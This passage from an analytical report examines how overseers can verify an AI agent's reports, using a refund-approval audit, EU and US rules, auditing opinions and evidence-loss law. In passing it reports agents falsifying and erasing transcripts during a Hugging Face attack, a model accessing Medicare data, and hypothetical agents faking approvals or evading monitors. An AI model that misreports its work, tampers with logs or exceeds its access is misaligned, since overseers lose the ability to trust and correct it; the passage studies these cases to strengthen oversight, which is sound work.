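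The time limits are also mismatched. The AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, but companies need to keep the logs for only six months. The Office can order a company to keep records for longer, but this helps only if it knows to ask before the records are deleted.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from their providers, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Under these rules, a false or incomplete answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the rules, €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is a better arrangement. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. In its draft guidance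 on incident reports, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73.

### The refund claim under the EU logging duty

A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary customer refunds. But suppose the duties did cover it, and the retailer and the developer both complied in full.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A manager's approval of a refund is most clearly relevant to the third purpose, but the article doesn't mention approvals. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't expressly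 require a refund log to name the approver, although the claim that a manager approved the refund depends on that name.

| What the auditor needs | What the EU duties guarantee | What she still could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund the agent paid | A log that the system generates about itself | That no refund is missing from the log |
| The approver, payee and maximum amount | None of these fields by name | That a manager approved this payment |
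| Rejections as well as approvals | Neither by name | That "approved" was the manager's last answer |
| Entries unchanged since March | No signature or outside checkpoint in Article 12 | That nobody rewrote the log |
| Records that survive until the audit | Six months' retention | Anything about March, if the audit starts in October and the logs are gone |
| A manager who understood the request | A trained overseer with authority | That she read this request |

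Everyone involved could follow these rules and still miss the false approval of refund 31207. The log would contain the entry "approved by J. Ortiz", and the retailer would keep it for six months. Nobody would have to report it as a serious incident, because that term covers events such as deaths, serious property damage and failures of critical infrastructure.

The auditor could settle the claim with the payment processor's list and the approval system's records. The AI Act's retention duty does not cover either one because the agent does not generate them, although accounting law may require the retailer to keep some of the same information. The duty covers only the agent's own log, which is the least useful of the three records in the rewritten claim. This supports Zhao's argument that logging alone cannot settle a claim.

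The retailer could fill most of these gaps by contract. It could require the developer to log each approval number with its order, payee and amount, send a daily copy to an outside party, and keep everything until the year's audit is finished.

### Standards that are not finished

Technical standards could make Article 12 more specific and largely determine what a log must contain in practice. When the Commission formally recognises a European standard for the AI Act, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

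Zhao reports that in September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since late August, and the European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. If the European standard required an approver's name and the details of what she approved, it would fill the second gap in the table. Filling the first gap would require a record that the agent does not write.

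*AI Identity Management System*, the IETF draft discussed earlier, covers how an agent proves its identity and gets permission to act. It requires audit records that reveal tampering, and it specifies that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a permission from a separate server. A retailer following it could not treat the field that the agent filled in for Ortiz as an approval. But the draft lets each company write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance, and it creates no legal duty because it is a work in progress.

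A July 2026 draft from NIST, the American standards institute, provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set place to describe an approval step. Zhao proposes that documentation standards also require each deployment to name a second writer to record every kind of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely.

### American state laws and the White House Accord

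California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models, not the retailers that use them. Their laws address catastrophic risks and do not require records of individual refunds.

| | What the company reports | What an outsider must verify | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Its safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks of using its models internally | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
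| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar information, with incidents due within 72 hours | Nothing, though a new state office oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These laws mostly attach legal consequences to what a company says about itself. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

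The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified transcripts during a test of hacking ability, so that exception probably would not cover them. It is harder to say whether their behaviour increased catastrophic risk enough to require a report. The developer makes that judgment first, and a regulator who receives no report may not know that the question arose.

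SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals less than half an hour of revenue. If a false report let the developer launch a model even one day earlier, the gain could far exceed the fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits may well deter it more than the statute does. The EU's 3% limit would be $600 million for the same developer.

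Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California also passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Requiring audits improves on self-reporting, but an auditor working at the lowest assurance level described earlier would still take much of the company's account on trust.

The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, whereas one that files a false report in California can be fined, even if only a small amount. The accord may still be useful for a time, since it commits its signatories to outside auditors before Illinois requires them. An overseer should check any claim that a company "follows the accord", starting with whom the company appointed as auditor and what that auditor was allowed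 to examine.

### Objections to broader logging

The most serious objection is privacy. A full transcript of the refund agent's work would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a log of approvals would also record how each manager spends her day. Under the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU law on data protection, privacy and confidential communications still applies to any personal data that companies process to meet their duties under the AI Act.

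Zhao replies that the second writer should keep only the fields needed for a verdict, with limits on who can read them and for how long. For the refunds, those fields are an order number, an amount, a payee reference, an approver and a time. The auditor can then match payments with approvals without reading any complaints. This works less well when something unexpected goes wrong, because investigators may need the text that the retailer did not keep. A reasonable compromise is to keep full transcripts for a short period, with an order to preserve them after an incident.

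Companies also object to the cost. EU lawmakers accepted that the AI Act's compliance burden was heavier than expected, and the amendment simplifies documentation for smaller firms. Storage is rarely the main expense. At one kilobyte each, records of all 40,000 refunds would need about 40 megabytes a month. Connecting the approval system to the payment processor and paying someone to investigate mismatches would each cost more. Those expenses are easier to justify for payments above $500 than for every message the agent sends, so the strictest duties should apply to consequential actions.

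A detailed log is also a security risk, since it can contain passwords and trade secrets or show an attacker how the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms they hire to test their security. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditor could not check the summary against the records.

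## How far should an overseer rely on a given report?

Laws, contracts and a company's goodwill determine which records the retailer's auditor can get. She then has to decide what to do with the agent's report that a person approved every refund above $500. She can accept it, accept it as evidence for a narrower claim, accept it provisionally and check later, withhold judgement, or reject it.

### Degrees of reliance

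Financial auditors face a similar choice when they sign an opinion on a company's accounts. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* allows three kinds of opinion besides a clean one. The choice among them depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is *pervasive*. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, affects or could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that are essential to understanding the accounts.

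| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts do not give a true and fair view. In a disclaimer, she states that she expresses no opinion, and she may say only that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, not that she audited them. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) keeps the same scheme for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

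The standard covers accounts, so it applies to an agent's report only by analogy:

| Degree of reliance | Example from the refunds | Closest opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Both lists are complete, and every large payment matches an earlier approval | Clean |
| Accept for a narrower claim | Approval records are missing for one afternoon | Qualified |
| Accept provisionally | A first sample is clean, and full matching will finish in ten days | None |
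| Withhold judgement | Approval records are missing for the whole month | Disclaimer |
| Reject | A complete approval log has no entry for 600 of the 2,000 large refunds | Adverse |

A single unapproved refund doesn't fit neatly into this table, because it is not pervasive but still makes the claim about "every" large refund false. The refund auditor should reject the original claim and, if the evidence allows, accept a narrower one: managers approved every large refund except number 31207.

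Under the standard, an auditor who knows of an error begins her qualified opinion with "except for the effects of" the matter, and one who lacks evidence begins with "except for the possible effects of" it, so a reader can tell whether she found something wrong or could not check. The standard does not allow "subject to" because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. An overseer who accepts an agent's report "subject to the completeness of the logs" makes the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether she tested their completeness.

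An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Similarly, an overseer who withholds judgement on the approvals should be careful about adding that every signature in the log was valid, because even if that is true, it could reassure readers more than it should.

The standard has no equivalent of provisional acceptance. The nearest proposal is from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. They point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. The refund auditor could accept the March report until 15 April, provided the retailer finishes the full matching by then and keeps the same model and payment route. If the retailer misses the date, her acceptance should end, because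 provisional acceptance otherwise easily becomes permanent.

### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose the retailer wants to let the agent pay suppliers as well, and is relying on the refund report to show that the approval step works. If the report is false, the expansion will lose $5 million. A thorough check costs $30,000. The retailer should check if

$$p\times d\times L>C$$

where *p* is the chance that the report is false, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss that the retailer would then avoid, and *C* is the cost of the check. With a 2% chance of a false report and a check that would reveal 80% of false ones, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 million = $80,000, so the retailer should pay for it. In 1,000 such decisions, 20 reports would be false and the check would expose 16 of them. It would save $80 million and cost $30 million.

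*L* is the avoidable part of the loss. If the retailer would expand whatever the auditor found, *L* is zero and the check is a waste of money. If the result arrives after the retailer has spent half the money, *L* is $2.5 million.

An overseer can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. If the first check finds nothing wrong, the chance that the report is false falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Repeating the check would then be worth about $16,000 at best, which is less than it costs. It would be worth even less if the second check tended to miss the same things as the first.

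### Irreversible harm and unknown error rates

The rule works by averaging, which is reasonable for a retailer that makes many such decisions and can absorb a bad one. Averaging is much less reasonable when one mistake could kill people or bankrupt the firm, because savings elsewhere do not make up for that.

The timing of a check is also critical. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that anyone can download, and an agent reports that it has removed the model's ability to help with a dangerous task. If the report is wrong, checking it before publication could prevent all of the harm, but a week later people will already have copies, and a check could prevent almost none of it.

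For harm of this kind, an overseer can set a ceiling on the chance that the report is false and refuse to proceed until the evidence gets below it. If the ceiling is 0.1%, the single check above is not enough, because it leaves a 0.4% chance. A second check that is just as good, and misses different things, would bring it down to 0.08%. The cost rule rejected that second check, and the ceiling requires it. (Someone still has to choose the ceiling, and the calculation depends on the 2% starting figure.)

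That starting figure is often a guess. In the supplier example, the $30,000 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false report exceeds 0.75%. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the check could be worth anything from $4,000 to $400,000. To show by the rule of three that the rate is below 0.75%, the retailer would need 400 past reports that someone had thoroughly checked and found true, which would take 33 years to collect at one report a month.

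Not knowing the rate is usually a reason to check. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is 3.7%, which makes the check worth $148,000. Most of that average comes from the 10% figure, so an overseer who uses a middle figure instead will check too little.

### Who bears the uncertainty when records are missing?

Sometimes the records are gone and no amount of checking will help. Zhao treats the verdict in such cases as undecidable and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. An overseer could treat the gap as neutral, draw an *adverse inference* by presuming that the missing records were unfavourable, or put the burden of proof on the operator, which then fails unless it can prove its claim another way.

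Before choosing, she should look for a substitute. Under the auditing standard, a missing record does not limit the audit if the auditor can get enough evidence by other means. American federal courts take a similar approach to lost electronic evidence. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, a case described by Mondaq, the court denied the defendant's request for an adverse inference over an unedited podcast recording because the defendant had not shown that the recording could not be restored or replaced.

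The rule in that case was Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a commentary in the journal Judicature, explains how it works:

1. The party must have had a duty to preserve the information, usually because someone had sued or a lawsuit was reasonably foreseeable.
2. The party must have lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. A flood may excuse the loss, although the court can ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it.
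3. Nobody can restore or replace it.
4. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring the party from arguing certain points.
5. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

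Before 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence. Allman (2024) describes the present requirement as "specific intent". Courts can be harsher about physical evidence, which the rule does not cover. In one case against General Motors, the plaintiff destroyed the car at issue, perhaps through negligence, before the company could examine it. The appeals court held that dismissal was justified whatever the plaintiff had intended, because General Motors could no longer defend itself.

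The requirement of intent makes sense in terms of probability. Suppose accidents destroy a month's approval records in 1% of months, and a retailer also deliberately deletes them in 30% of the months with unapproved refunds. An auditor starts out 90% confident in the claim that a month had no unapproved refunds. Of 1,000 months, the claim is true in 900, and nine of those lose their records. It is false in 100, and about 31 of those lose theirs. When she finds the records gone, her confidence should fall to 23%. If accidents happened in 10% of months, it should fall only to 71%. If the storage company confirms that the same fault hit its other customers that night, her confidence should stay close to 90%.

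Now suppose the retailer has lost the approval records for the last week of March, when managers were slow to answer. In one version, a storage system failed. In the other, an employee deleted the records two days after the auditor announced her visit.

| Rule | Innocent storage failure | Deliberate deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the gap as neutral | Fair to the retailer, but the auditor still cannot support the claim for that week | Rewards the deletion, since "undecidable" is better for the retailer than "contradicted" |
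| Adverse inference if there was intent | No inference, so the same result as above | Removes the reward, but only if someone can show intent |
| Burden of proof on the operator | The retailer pays for an accident, unless it kept a second copy | Removes the reward without proof of intent, if failing to prove a claim costs as much as breaking the policy |

An auditor cannot compel witnesses as a court can, so she often cannot show intent. Intent is also an awkward test if the agent deleted the records itself. Some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to erase parts of their transcripts, but that does not mean anyone at OpenAI wanted them gone.

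These are good reasons to put the burden on the operator when the question is whether to rely on the report or give the agent more authority. The operator chose the storage system and could have paid for a second copy, while the auditor could do neither. The auditing standard is similar. If a fire destroys a company's accounts, the auditor can't give a clean opinion on them, even if the company was blameless. But she doesn't give an adverse opinion either, because she hasn't found the accounts to be wrong.

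Before concluding that the agent skipped approvals, however, the auditor should have some sign that the loss was deliberate, or other evidence of the violation. If the retailer was careless but not dishonest, she can refuse to let it substitute the agent's own log for the missing week, a middle course like the court's fourth step.

A refusal to hand over surviving records should raise more suspicion than an accidental loss. Under the standard, the auditor must ask managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she must normally tell the board and look for other evidence. If she finds none and any errors could be pervasive, she must resign if the law allows it, or disclaim an opinion if it doesn't. She may also need to raise her estimate of the risk of fraud.

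### Evidence thresholds, and the work they could stop

Some researchers have proposed fixed thresholds. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades on their scales for control, technology and evidence:

| Use of the agent | Who audits | The auditor's AI tools | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | At least a second internal team | A different version of the model | Provider's logs |
| High-risk | A separate organisation | A different vendor's model | Signed logs with an outside witness |
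| Safety-critical | Someone appointed by an outside party, with enforceable access | A different vendor's model | Records from attested hardware |

A named person with authority to withhold the opinion must sign it at every level. Ghanem and Al-Bander call these minimums provisional until someone measures how such audits perform. In their invoice model, an audit that only just meets the high-risk minimum catches fewer than half of the faults caused by a hidden instruction, so an overseer should not treat meeting the minimum as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

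Other proposals use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that industries from car-making to healthcare have adopted safety cases, and that researchers increasingly apply such methods to the most advanced AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) asked how much confidence the main claim of a safety case deserves. They tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and found this difficult, although the attempt could improve the argument.

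A confidence threshold for a report's main claim is hard to meet when that claim depends on many others. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would need to be about 99.5% likely.

Barrett and colleagues propose having language models estimate the supporting probabilities with the Delphi method, in which panelists make separate estimates, read each other's reasoning and then revise. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but not necessarily accurate, since the models on a panel can share blind spots. They also suggest ranking the ways an argument could fail so that developers can investigate them efficiently, which seems more useful to an overseer with a limited budget.

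The main objection to strict thresholds is that they would stop useful work. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps records that meet the high-risk minimum. If agents had to stop at every gap, most would have to stop now. Delay also does harm, for example to customers waiting for refunds or users waiting for a security fix.

The checking rule accounts for delay if *C* includes its cost. If the $30,000 check also postponed a supplier project worth $60,000 a month by one month, the total cost would be $90,000. That is more than the $80,000 the check is worth, so the retailer should go ahead without it. For irreversible harm, where the ceiling applies, the cost of delay is a weaker reason to skip the check.

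An overseer can also withhold judgement on a report without stopping all the work it describes. If the auditor cannot confirm the approvals, the retailer can have people issue the refunds above $500 and leave the other 38,000, or 95%, to the agent. OpenAI made a similarly selective pause after the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A developer can evidently pause its riskiest project while continuing other work, though outsiders cannot easily judge whether this pause was worthwhile.

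### Three reports

The table applies all this to the refund claim, an agent's statement that it ran a safety test, and a developer's statement that no serious incident occurred. The details are invented.

| Report | Minimum evidence | Permitted wording | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person approved every refund above $500." | The processor's complete list of payments, matched to earlier approvals in a system the agent cannot write to; a check that the agent had no other way to pay a card or bank account | "Every refund that the agent paid to a card or bank account in March, and that needed approval under version 4 of the policy, had an earlier approval from a manager's account." | One unapproved refund; a second payment route; a truncated export; a sign that the agent used a manager's account |
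| "I ran the safety test and the model passed." | A log from outside the harness showing that the test started, how many cases it ran and its exit code; hashes of the model and the test | "Version 3 of the test ran all 400 cases on model M on 4 November, and the test program reported no failures." | A different model in use; a change to the model or its tools; answers leaked to the model; a fault in the test |
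| "No serious incident occurred this quarter." | A definition of "serious"; counts of runs started and monitored; results for planted incidents; the incident log; private interviews with staff the overseer chooses; a source outside the company | "The developer identified no incident that met definition D. Its monitors read 98% of runs and caught 45 of 50 planted incidents." | A late discovery; runs missing from the count; an outside complaint; an alert that staff wrongly dismissed |

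If the approval records for the last week of March are missing, the auditor can accept the refund claim for 1 to 24 March. Whether she may instead give a qualified opinion on the whole month is a matter of judgement. The missing week contains 400 of the 2,000 large refunds, arguably a substantial proportion, and is when the agent was most likely to skip approvals. It would be safer to accept the narrower claim and withhold judgement on the whole month.

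For the safety test, a rerun is often the best evidence because it doesn't depend on the first run's records. Suppose a rerun costs $200 and there is a 5% chance that the report is false. If the rerun would catch a false report 90% of the time, and catching one would save the developer $50,000, the expected saving is $2,250, well above the cost of the rerun. If the overseer has only the agent's message, she can write that the agent reported running the test and that nobody has confirmed it. In either case, she cannot write that the model is safe, since the test may not measure what matters or the model may have recognised that it was a test.

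The developer's statement is the hardest to support, because no payment processor keeps a list of incidents. Assuming that real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones, the figures in the table imply that the monitors would catch a given incident about 88% of the time. If the overseer had initially put the chance of an incident at 10%, the lack of an alert would lower it to 1.3%, but she still couldn't write that none occurred.

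She should also accept the statement only provisionally, because developers may discover incidents months later. If OpenAI had signed a statement on 1 July covering April to June 2026, it would not yet have known that its model had accessed Medicare's data in June. That access would have made the statement false only if it met the definition of "serious". She could require the developer to review the quarter again after 90 days and sign a second statement, and let her acceptance lapse if it did not.
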